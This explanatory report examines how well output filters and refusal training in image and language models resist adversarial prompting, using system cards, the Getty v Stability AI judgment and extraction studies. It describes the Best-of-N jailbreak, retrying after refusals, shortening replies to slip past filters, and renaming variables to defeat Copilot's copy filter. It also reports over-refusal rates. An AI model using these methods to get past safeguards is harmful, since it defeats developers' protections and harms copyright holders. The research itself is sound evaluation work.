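# How well output filters and refusal training hold against adversarial prompting in generative models

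## What do output filters and refusal training do?

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new text, images or other media in response to a prompt, usually a written request. They learn from very large collections of existing material and sometimes copy parts of it, such as a passage from a novel, a block of someone's code or a photo agency's logo. They can also produce harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers use safeguards, mainly output filters and refusal training, to keep both kinds of content from the public. An output filter checks what a model has generated and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. Refusal training takes place after the model has acquired its general abilities and trains the model itself to decline prohibited requests.

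An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input designed to draw out prohibited content despite the safeguards. What it has to defeat depends on where each safeguard acts as a deployed system handles a request.

### One request, step by step

A system card is a developer's public account of a model's testing and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a current image generator in enough detail to work through an example. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a real politician in a compromising scene.

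OpenAI first applied a training-data filter to reduce personal information and harmful material in the data the model learned from. When a user sends a request, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies, and the system rejects it if it fails. OpenAI calls this step "upstream refusals", but the image model plays no part in it, so it is really an input filter, which checks the prompt before the model answers. (The crudest input filter is a prompt block, a list of words or requests that the system always rejects.) If the request passes, a second model, trained to reason about intent and policy, checks the text again along with any pictures the user uploaded. If the request passes this check too, the image model draws the picture, and the user receives it only if it passes a final check by the second model.

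OpenAI tested this whole chain on prompts that its staff had written to produce violating images. With the main model, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture and 21.9% in a block, while 1.09% would have shown the user a violating picture. For sexual content, the figures were 10.4% safe pictures, 89.1% blocks and 0.52% violations. The "blocked" figure combines requests stopped before a picture was generated with pictures stopped afterward, so it does not show how many violating pictures the model generated. OpenAI was also testing its own system, used automatic labels, and describes the prompts as unrepresentative of ordinary traffic.

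Chatbots have much the same layout. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write it as

$$\text{Filter}(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P)))$$

where $P$ is the prompt, the inner filter checks the input, LLM is the language model and the outer filter checks the answer. Refusal training has no term of its own because it acts inside the LLM. On their definition a jailbreak succeeds only if the prompt passes the inner filter, the answer passes the outer one, and the answer that comes out is still harmful. An attack that beats the model alone has done only part of the job.

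In an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) measured the layers separately for an earlier image generator. It built an automatic test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had attacked the system by hand. With only prompt and output blocking, the violation rate was 4.5%, and the over-refusal rate, the share of permitted requests that were blocked or refused, was 5.9%. Adding the chat model's own refusals reduced violations to 2.9% but raised over-refusal to 14.4%. The permitted requests came from adversarial conversations, and everyday ones probably fare better.

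### What a filter does to the probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole output, so for any prompt $x$ the model defines a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for every possible output $y$. Image generators also define a probability distribution over pictures, though the probability of a particular picture is hard to compute.

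Now suppose the developer adds an output filter that discards any output that fails the check and has the model try again until one passes. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, call this "retroactive censoring". Users of the filtered system face a new distribution $q$:

$$q(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(y \mid x)}{Z(x)} & \text{if the filter passes } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

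Here $Z(x)$ is the total probability of all outputs that pass. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the ideal result of banning a set of outputs, and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) uses the same formula for a filter that rejects text by its score. Since $Z(x)$ is at most 1, dividing by it never makes a passing output less likely. Harmful outputs that the filter misses become slightly more common, by the same factor as harmless outputs that pass.

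In a toy example, a model responds to a prompt with a harmless answer 90% of the time, an exact copy of a training text 8% of the time, and a near-copy with a few words changed 2% of the time. The copies come from memorisation, which means the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) encode particular training examples. Prompting a model to reproduce these examples is called extraction. The developer installs a filter that catches only exact matches.

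| Output | Model alone | Filter resamples | Filter returns a refusal notice | Token-by-token blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | 90% | 97.8% | 90% | 90% |
| Exact copy | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-copy | 2% | 2.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Refusal notice | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The resampling filter leaves $Z = 0.92$ of the original probability, so the near-copy's probability rises from 2% to $2/92$, or about 2.2%. A filter that replaces the blocked text with a refusal notice leaves the near-copy at 2%. Both filters remove the exact copy without changing the model.

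The last column covers a different design, which checks the text as the model writes it and forbids any token that would complete a banned string. Melcer and colleagues illustrate its side effect with a model that writes two letters, each A or B, and gives each of the four possible strings a probability of 25%. If AA is banned, the other three should rise to a third each. But a system that has already written A can only continue with B, so AB gets all of AA's probability and rises to 50%. Melcer and colleagues point out that AB would reach 50% even if the model almost never wrote B after A. In the toy case, if the near-copy is the only other way to continue the copy's opening words, this design raises its probability from 2% to 10%, so a filter against copying can make near-copying more frequent.

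Resampling avoids this distortion but takes more computation. The average number of attempts is $1/Z(x)$, which is about 1.09 when $Z(x)$ is 0.92 but becomes impractically large when nearly every output fails. If each token has a 1% chance of a violation, an output of 200 tokens needs about 7 attempts on average and one of 1,000 tokens needs about 23,000. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a faster method that still samples exactly from $q$. However, Ippolito and colleagues note that when the model is close to certain of a memorised string, retroactive censoring in effect leaves the user with no answer.

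### What training changes

Refusal training changes the model's weights, and so changes $p$ itself. In the toy case, it might cut the probability of the exact copy from 8% to 0.4% and of the near-copy from 2% to 0.1%, with most of the difference going to a sentence that declines the request. (These numbers are invented.) Making near-copies less likely would be an advantage over the exact-match filter, which does nothing about them.

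Refusal training lowers the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of a prohibited output $y$ for the prompts $x$ in the training examples and, if it generalises well, for similar prompts. The probability may still be high for other prompts, and attackers try to find them. To get past an output filter that checks only $y$, an attacker has to get the model to answer in a form that the filter misses. Rewording the request doesn't help unless it changes the answer in this way.

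*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) classes output filters and refusal training as suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the model could never produce them. The paper distinguishes suppression from removal, which means training a model without the unwanted examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly groups training-data filtering with other "capability limitation" methods, which aim to keep a model from having unwanted knowledge in the first place.

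Removing examples from a model's training data can leave it able to generate the same content. A model trained without a particular phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like and may generate that one. Bogen and colleagues also discuss CommonCanvas, an image model whose only training pictures of Mickey Mouse were personal photographs in which he appears. Even without the studio's own images, the model could draw Mickey Mouse when prompted with his name.

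### Three meanings of "can"

Disputes over whether a model "can" produce something often run three questions together.

One question is whether the model's weights can produce the content at all. Strictly speaking, they almost always can, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, so every string has some chance of appearing. A more useful test is whether some prompt draws out the content with a probability high enough to matter. The standard definition of memorisation uses this kind of test, counting a string as memorised if it occurs in the training data and some prompt makes the model output it. Filters don't affect what the weights can produce. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and train it further to undo the refusals.

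A safeguard that blocks most single attempts can still fail against a user who rewords the request and keeps trying. In the toy case, with the filter that returns a notice, the near-copy appears in 2% of attempts. A user who sends the same prompt 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once, and after 100 attempts the chance is 87%.

The rate at which ordinary users see harmful output is an average over the requests people actually send. A filter can bring this rate close to zero without changing the model's weights, even if a patient attacker can still get past it.

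Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one language model with identical weights. Fable is on general release, with added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. The underlying model can therefore produce the same things in both configurations, and only the conditions of release differ. The card is inconsistent about Mythos, describing it as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary and "no safeguards" in a later passage. The first description is more accurate, since the card also reports that Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. During training, Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives a better indication of what the model can do when it does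 not refuse.

Evidence on one of these questions is often weak evidence on another. As Bogen and colleagues write, "Models are not equivalent to their outputs." Researchers usually judge whether a model has lost some piece of knowledge by prompting it and reading the answers, but the knowledge may still be in the weights even if none of the answers reveal it.

### Matching and judging

How well a filter works depends partly on whether anyone can specify what it should catch. Verbatim text is easy to specify. The filter compares the output with the training data and rejects any shared run of words above a set length. Ippolito and colleagues describe the trade-off in choosing that length. If it is too short, the filter blocks common phrases, but if it is too long, the filter misses real copies.

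Ownership marks are nearly as well defined. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, drew the Getty Images watermark into some of its pictures. Software can compare a reproduced watermark with a fixed original, but the copy may be warped or half legible, so the software needs a rule for how close is close enough.

With protected works, that rule is a legal judgement. US copyright covers outputs that are "substantially similar" to a work in their expression, and Bogen and colleagues argue that no measure of similarity lets a program decide this for all works. Copying a colour scheme, for example, may matter for one work and not for another. A method that suppresses copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of another. They add that a filter cannot remove a character from a system entirely, because a filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, so the system still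 contains information about him even if the image model does not.

Child-safety teams have long matched images against databases of known abuse material, but this method cannot recognise new images, and harmful content is often new. OpenAI (2026) has published a model card for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, meant to fill that gap. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that the classifier examines an image's visual features and gives a risk score that helps human reviewers decide what to look at first. In OpenAI's early internal tests, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as the existing system.

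Harmful instructions are even harder to classify, because the same explanation of a software flaw can help someone repair it or exploit it. A classifier still has to decide which explanations to block. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepts that its classifiers will keep blocking some benign requests.

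## Did filtering remove Getty's watermark from Stable Diffusion?

Filtering the training data probably made Getty's watermark rare in later versions of Stable Diffusion, but Getty could still get those versions to draw it. The evidence comes from *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a judgment of the High Court of Justice. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, partly because the image generator sometimes reproduced Getty's watermark. The case went to trial in London in June 2025. The judgment is technically detailed because both sides ran experiments on several versions of the model and the court read Stability's internal messages.

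The developers filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data. By the end of the trial, Stability had also blocked certain prompts in response to a separate complaint about copied photographs, but the judgment records no test of that block.

### How the model learned the mark

Pictures on Getty's websites carry a grey translucent banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, a stock-photo site that Getty owns. Customers who buy a licence get a copy without the banner. Every version of Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, collected from the web. Stability admitted that one large part of the list included about 12.3 million Getty items.

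Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, gave expert evidence for Getty, and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg did so for Stability. They agreed on nearly everything, including that the watermark appears because of memorisation. The most likely cause of memorisation is duplication, either because the data contains many copies of the same image or because training uses it repeatedly. They cited an earlier study that found memorisation of images with 200 to 3,000 duplicates.

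The same Getty watermark appeared on many different photographs in the training data, so Stable Diffusion learned it as something it could add to a new picture. If the data had instead contained one watermarked photograph thousands of times, the model would have memorised the whole photograph, including the watermark.

One can try to extract a memorised photograph by prompting with its caption, but the model saw the watermark alongside many different captions, so it is hard to predict which prompts will produce it. The rate at which the model draws the mark depends on the mix of prompts. Shortly before the first release, a prompt engineer at Stability reported a Getty-like mark in about one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. In October 2022 a user told Getty about a prompt that put the iStock mark on well over half of the results.

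### Filtering the training data

The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, saw no evidence of a watermark filter in the initial training of v1.1, the first version. For v1.2, the developers resumed training on filtered data, dropping pictures that software rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark. Brox could not say whether that threshold was strict or how many watermarked pictures got through. If v1.2 continued from the weights of v1.1, as "resumed" suggests, it had presumably started to learn the watermark before anyone filtered the data.

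Version 2.0, from November 2022, is a cleaner test because Stability trained it from scratch on a new dataset. The experts thought Stability had probably used watermark filters for it and later versions, and the judge found that the attempt to filter v2.0's data had not entirely succeeded. Getty had collected 26 pictures bearing its watermark that people had generated outside the experiments, and four usable ones came from v2.1, which was developed from v2.0. The known prompts were plain, such as a request for a Japanese temple garden. The user who made that request reported something like the Getty banner on half of the pictures, and telling the model to leave out text did not remove it.

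A filter can catch nearly everything and still leave a lot behind. Suppose that all 12.3 million Getty items carried the mark and that the filter missed 1% of them. The model would still see 123,000 marked pictures, many times the 3,000 duplicates at the top of the range for photographs. (The 1% is invented, and the experts did not know whether a watermark needs as many repetitions as a photograph.)

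Stability ran into the problem again while developing SD XL, its 2023 model. In February 2023, an employee wrote that half of the data had some kind of watermark. In March, colleagues discussed a picture with a Getty watermark that an unreleased version had generated. One thought it was a fluke because the team had already removed Getty's images, and blamed copies that people had posted on Pinterest. If that was right, removing images by source would not be enough. In another message, someone proposed returning to an earlier saved state of the model and resuming training on "dewatermarked" data.

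Within a week, an employee comparing two unreleased versions wrote that one produced a watermark "every other generation" and that he had not yet seen one from the other. Staff had also noticed furniture appearing in pictures at random, and one of them connected it with something they called the "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a filter or an added function. The furniture may have been a side effect of removing the watermark, but the messages give too little detail to be sure.

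Although Getty's staff and lawyers searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit, there is no evidence of watermarks in ordinary use from SD XL, released in mid-2023, or from v1.6, which came out later despite its number and shares SD XL's architecture. Getty argued that users throw away spoiled pictures without telling anyone. This is plausible, but Reddit users had complained about watermarks from earlier versions. The judge found the lack of evidence striking and inferred that the filter must have been good enough to keep the watermark out of ordinary use.

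In the same judgment, she wrote that there was no evidence of how effective the filters had been. The two statements are compatible, because she inferred the filters' effect from the results, and nobody had given figures for what the filters caught. But this inference is weaker evidence than a controlled test would give, because nobody trained the same model with and without the filter, and the versions differed in other ways, including the component that processes the prompt.

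### Getty's experiments

Farid and Getty's solicitors tried to get seven versions of Stable Diffusion to produce Getty's watermark. Emma Varty, one of the solicitors, took some prompts word for word from captions on Getty's websites, and Farid had ChatGPT reword them. Varty wrote the rest herself. Some imitated Getty's captions, and others used the phrases "news photo" or "vector art", which she thought might produce a watermark. The table shows how many watermarked pictures Getty relied on.

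| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Varty's own prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| v1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| v1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| v2.0 | 8 | none listed | 8 | 16 |
| v2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 |
| SD XL and v1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of these were Getty Images marks. The iStock mark appeared once in each of v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4, always with "vector art", and never in the v2 models.

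The counts are not attack success rates, because the judgment does not give the number of attempts on the earlier versions. Getty's 22 examples from v1.4 and 16 from v1.3 therefore do not show that v1.4 was worse. For SD XL and v1.6, the judgment reports that 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce the watermark yielded no marked pictures. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% on such prompts. Farid also accepted that he saw the watermark less often as the versions progressed.

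The later versions did produce Getty's watermark in a separate set of experiments, which Getty ran for its complaint about copied photographs. SD XL produced one distorted watermark, on a picture of Donald Glover. Version 1.6 produced three, all on pictures of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. The prompts for the Glover picture and one Gabba picture were copied captions, and the prompt for a second Gabba picture was a reworded caption. The judge disregarded the third Gabba picture because its prompt included Getty's name, and Getty had agreed not to rely on such prompts.

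The judgment does not record how many attempts these four pictures took, so they don't establish a rate either, but they show that both models could still produce the mark.

### Stability's experiments

To test prompts that nobody had designed to produce a watermark, Stability took 1,000 at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that users had given to the v1 models. It then made 4,000 requests to each of v1.4, v2.1, SD XL and v1.6, and got no watermarks. Brox, Stability's expert, said a million samples would have been better. He agreed that the test probably underestimated how common watermarks are, because the collection may lean towards artists.

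In another experiment, Stability used 525 Getty captions that people had typed into Getty's own image generator, and made about 2,100 pictures with each of the same four versions. Farid found marks in only one picture, which had two very distorted ones in a corner.

These experiments are weak evidence about SD XL because they missed a known problem in v1.4. Stability conceded that the v1 models drew watermarks to a "non-trivial" extent, and Getty had 22 examples from v1.4 alone, yet Stability reported no watermarks from v1.4 in either experiment. Getty's own failure to produce a watermark in 2,600 attempts is better evidence that the later models had improved, since its prompts had worked on the earlier ones.

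Stability also produced a random sample of 10,000 prompts that real users had sent to SD XL and v1.6 on three days in March and April 2025. The sample was meant to test whether people paste Getty captions into Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't directly measure how often watermarks appear. On Getty's generator, about 15 prompts in 10,000 matched at least five words of a Getty caption, and 3 matched at least twenty. Stability's sample had one match of five words or more, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which the judge considered too trite to have come from Getty. Getty's witness accepted that users of the two systems behave differently.

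The sample is good evidence that people rarely use pasted captions, but it doesn't prove that nobody does. DreamStudio, Stability's image-generation website, had reportedly made 170 million images by October 2022. If one in 100,000 of them had come from a pasted caption, that would be 1,700 images.

Stability held much better data, in the form of more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated. Even a modest random sample would have given a direct estimate of how often the watermark appeared. Stability's lawyers said that transferring the pictures would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty did not pursue the data. The judge later held this against Getty, which had the burden of proof.

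### Do contrived prompts count?

Stability asked the court to disregard Getty's experiments, arguing that real users do not write prompts like the ones Getty used. Getty replied that someone who wants a free substitute for one of its photographs might well paste in the caption, and that any kind of prompt can produce a watermark. The parties agreed that the experiments counted only if the prompts were representative of real use.

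The experts agreed on what the experiments could establish. Brox called them an "adversarial attack", which he did not mean as criticism, and accepted them as "a proof of existence". They showed that some prompts produce the watermark, but not how often users would see it. Farid agreed that measuring the probability would take far more prompts and far more pictures per prompt. Both thought that Getty's prompts probably produced the watermark more often than prompts in general would, and Farid accepted that captions from a company whose pictures were in the training data were more likely to bring out its watermark. Varty said that she was only interested in getting watermarks, even if the pictures were ugly or absurd.

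The judge rejected the prompts that copied, reworded or imitated captions, because there was no evidence that any real user of Stable Diffusion had got a watermark that way. She accepted "vector art" because users had posted watermarked pictures made with it. She also accepted "news photo", based on one example and Farid's evidence that people reuse stock phrases to get realistic results. The example was a picture of Donald Trump behind bars from v1.5, a version outside the case.

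That is thin evidence, but Getty did not have much to prove at this stage. For each version and each mark, it had to show that at least one user in the UK had probably generated a marked picture. Stability had not argued that a few cases were too trivial to matter. The High Court of Justice reached these findings:

| Version | Getty Images mark seen by a UK user? | iStock mark seen by a UK user? |
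|---|---|---|
| v1.2, v1.3, v1.4 | Probably | Probably |
| v2.0, v2.1 | Probably | No evidence |
| SD XL, v1.6 | No evidence | No evidence |

Getty won its trade mark infringement claim over iStock marks from the v1 models, as both identical and confusingly similar signs, and over Getty Images marks from the v2 models, as confusingly similar signs. The findings rested on three example pictures. For the v1 models, Stability was liable only for pictures made through its own hosted services, because an academic group, CompVis, had published the downloadable weights. The judge dismissed the trade mark claim over SD XL and v1.6. She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and could not tell how many similar pictures existed.

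Her reason for setting aside the four later pictures makes sense in trade mark law, which is concerned with what ordinary customers see. It does not apply to how well a safeguard resists attackers, who contrive their prompts and need no skill to paste in a caption. The four pictures therefore count fully as evidence here, and they show that filtering the training data did not make the watermark impossible to generate.

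### What the prompt block could reach

Getty had also claimed that Stable Diffusion's outputs copied its photographs, but it dropped this claim before closing submissions. Stability had by then blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, and Getty acknowledged that this gave it substantially what it would have won. The block therefore ended the claim without a ruling on whether the pictures infringed copyright or whether the block worked. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, a legal commentary, notes that the exact terms are unknown and doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory.

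Stability could refuse any prompt on its hosted services. Kate Hodesdon, a Stability engineer, described checks on both the prompt and the finished picture. The system also scanned prompts for celebrity names and changed them where necessary. She said the model itself "can produce any output".

Stability cannot block prompts from people who download the weights, because it never receives those prompts and users could delete any list of blocked prompts from the code. SD XL's weights were available for download, while Stability never published those of v1.6, so a prompt block could cover all authorised use of v1.6 but only the hosted use of SD XL. In August 2022, before the first public release, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, warned that people might take the open model and generate "horrible things" that the hosted service would have filtered.

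The judgment does not specify where Stability applied the block or whether it also stops reworded prompts. In the Gabba experiment, a copied caption and a reworded one both produced the watermark, and Brox testified that rewording should make little difference because the concepts in the text are what matter. He was talking about watermarks, but if the same is true of copied photographs, a user could get around a block that only matches exact prompts by changing a few words.

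### The appeal

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the model's weights rather than its outputs. Getty argued that Stability had imported the weights into the UK, and that they were an "infringing copy" because making them there would have infringed its copyright. The judge dismissed this secondary infringement claim, finding that the model does not store or reproduce Getty's works. On 16 December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point and refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

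Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed Getty's request that the Court of Appeal find Stability liable. The hearing was due in the week of 9 November 2026, and there is no ruling yet. If Getty wins, a prompt block or output filter would be no defence to this claim, because the alleged infringement is bringing the weights into the UK. Keeping the weights on servers abroad might be a defence, because users of a hosted service never download them.

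## Do safeguards against copying stop a language model from reproducing its training text?

Safeguards stop most word-for-word copying, and a filter can block almost every exact copy, but lightly altered copies still get through. Researchers have extracted nearly whole novels from deployed chatbots.

### Blocking exact copies

In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree, a filter meant to stop a language model from reproducing its training text. They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models trained on the Pile, a public 800 GB dataset.

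Before the model adds a token to its output, MemFree checks whether the ten-token sequence formed by the candidate and the nine tokens before it occurs in the training data. If it does, the system sets the candidate's probability to zero and draws from the remaining tokens. This has the same effect as drawing again until a token passes, but without running the model again. The system only needs to check the sequence that ends in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones.

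Searching 800 GB of text for every token would take far too long, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. It starts as a long row of zeros. To record a run of ten tokens, the program calculates seven positions from the run and puts a one in each. To look up a run, it calculates the run's seven positions again. If any of them holds a zero, the run is definitely not in the record. If all seven hold ones, the run is probably in the record, although other runs may have filled those positions. The filter therefore blocks every recorded run, and sometimes an unrecorded one too.

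The size of the filter in bits, $m$, depends on the number of recorded runs, $N$, and the accepted rate of false alarms, $f$:

$$m = -\frac{N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

Ippolito and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of 1%, at which the filter needs about 9.6 bits for each run it records. Recording every ten-token run in the Pile would have taken 40.5 GB. Models mostly memorise text that occurs many times, so the researchers recorded only runs that occur at least ten times, which shrank the filter to 1.6 GB. The filter performed 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

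If each lookup has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a 200-token answer with 200 lookups is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. A false alarm usually does no more than change the wording. Correct matches can cause more trouble, because some ordinary phrases are ten tokens long. For example, the filter would block "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", which is a problem for a model that summarises legislation.

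MemFree cut the number of test passages that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they were missing from the filter.

### Near-copies that pass

MemFree's rule allows near-copies. Once the system has changed one token, the model can write the next nine exactly as in the original, because no run of ten that includes the changed token matches the training text. If the model keeps returning to the memorised passage, one change in every ten tokens is enough to satisfy the rule, so a 50-token passage could pass with 45 of its original tokens.

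Ippolito and colleagues found near-copies that passed the MemFree filter, although nobody had prompted the model to evade it. Some had a misspelling or different punctuation, and others had "&" in place of "and". MemFree blocks one token at a time, and the most likely alternative to a blocked token is often a trivial variation, so the filter can make near-copies more likely. In 0.16% of samples, it made the output noticeably more similar to the original than it would have been unfiltered.

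The researchers counted near-copies using BLEU, a score of how many short runs of words two texts share, with 1 for identical texts. They counted a passage as memorised if it scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. By this measure, unfiltered models reproduced up to twice as much memorised text as exact matching had counted. The researchers warned that the measure could overcount or undercount. All the examples they inspected above the threshold were clearly memorised, but so were some below it.

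The researchers also tested whether larger models would reproduce a memorised text in an altered form. They gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences. One version of the model continued 30 of them almost word for word. When the researchers put the prompts in lower case, it still continued 25, also in lower case. A filter could ignore capitals, but the number of possible alterations is unlimited, and more capable models can handle more of them. Training methods with formal guarantees against memorisation exist, but at the time they produced noticeably worse models.

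### GitHub Copilot's filter

GitHub added a filter of this kind to Copilot, its AI coding assistant. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) reports that users had been able since June of that year to block any suggestion of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot with this option on. Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake in its original form, but it produced the whole function in a new style when they changed the style of the surrounding code, for example by giving the variables French names. Given unaltered prompts, it also produced near-copies with different capitalization or small errors. These were individual examples, so they don't give a failure rate. GitHub had not published its matching algorithm.

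GitHub has mainly changed what happens after Copilot finds that a suggestion matches public code. GitHub (2023) announced a test version of a feature that lists the repositories containing the matching code and their licences, and later made it generally available. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot now either discards a match or shows it with these references. If Copilot shows the match, the user still receives the copied code and decides whether to credit the source or remove the code. According to GitHub, some Copilot products can't block matches and only show references.

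GitHub's filter still compares about 150 characters of code against an index of GitHub's public repositories, which is refreshed every few months. It therefore cannot catch code that the model learned from other websites unless a copy is also on GitHub. Renaming variables defeated the filter in 2022, and the documentation describes no check for this. GitHub reports that less than 1% of suggestions match, but this figure covers ordinary use and counts only the copies that the filter finds.

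### Novels from deployed chatbots

Chatbots combine filters with refusal training. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could extract entire books despite both safeguards. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four deployed models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

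In the first of two phases, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so for those two the researchers used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends random variations of a request until one succeeds. They allowed up to 10,000 variations. If a model's reply contained a long enough run of the real text, they moved to the second phase, in which they repeatedly asked for more without supplying any further text from the book. They continued until the model refused, announced the end of the book or hit a limit.

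To measure the result, they defined near-verbatim recall:

$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of words in the book, and $m$ is the number of words the model reproduced in long matching blocks, in the right order. To find the blocks, a program first locates exact matches between the book and the output. It joins neighbouring matches if no more than two words separate them, and drops any block shorter than 20 words. It then joins blocks across gaps of up to ten words and drops any that are still shorter than 100 words. The words in the gaps don't count towards $m$. Accurately quoted sentences scattered through the output therefore score zero, and a high score is very hard to explain without memorisation.

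For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run on each model gave these results:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

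Most of the other experiments yielded 10% or less. Claude was the main exception, reproducing at least 94% of four books, two of which (this novel and *1984*) are in copyright in the United States. The first phase failed on all four models for *The Duchess War* and for a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers included as a control because the models could not have trained on it. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, so an average book would probably yield less.

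The low percentages still represent a fair amount of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. The near-verbatim recall measure also does not count imitation. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output followed the characters and events of the opening scene in different words. Copyright can cover that kind of copying too, although Ahmed and colleagues did not assess whether these passages would infringe.

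The table is not a ranking of the models. The researchers adjusted reply length and other settings separately for each model, and picked those that extracted the most text. They didn't try the jailbreak on Gemini or Grok, where it might have changed the result. The scores also depend on both how much of the book each model memorised and how well its safeguards worked, and the experiment can't separate the two.

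GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more of the text when they started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. Sometimes the model refused a request and later accepted an identical one. The 4.0% figure therefore partly reflects where the model happened to refuse, not just how much it had memorised.

The researchers also ran into output filters. After several requests, Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. Changing the settings and rewording the request made this less common. With Claude, asking for shorter replies prevented refusals, possibly because a system that checks each reply separately may detect only a short quotation, even when the user is collecting the whole book.

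### How much of a book is in the weights?

Open-weight models allow a more direct measurement, because researchers can calculate the probability of a passage without waiting for the model to generate it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They used versions that simply continue a text and have no refusal training.

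They took overlapping 100-token passages from throughout each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average. The test is demanding because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

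Cooper and colleagues tested the threshold on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in the example they report reached even $10^{-13}$%. A passage that meets the threshold is therefore very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Most models had memorised little of most books, with some striking exceptions. The table shows the share of each book's text that the model could produce with at least the stated probability. Developers trained all three models on Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes both titles.

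| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Developers can cite that average as evidence that memorisation is rare, but it is a poor guide to any particular book. The model memorised nearly all of a novel by J. K. Rowling but almost none of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Llama's developer, Meta, for copyright infringement.

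These percentages are not comparable with near-verbatim recall, because Cooper and colleagues supplied real text from the book for every passage, whereas Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the opening. Cooper and colleagues also ran a test closer to the chatbot experiment. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, they got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. They needed no jailbreak, and they could control how the program chose each token, which users of a hosted chatbot generally cannot do.

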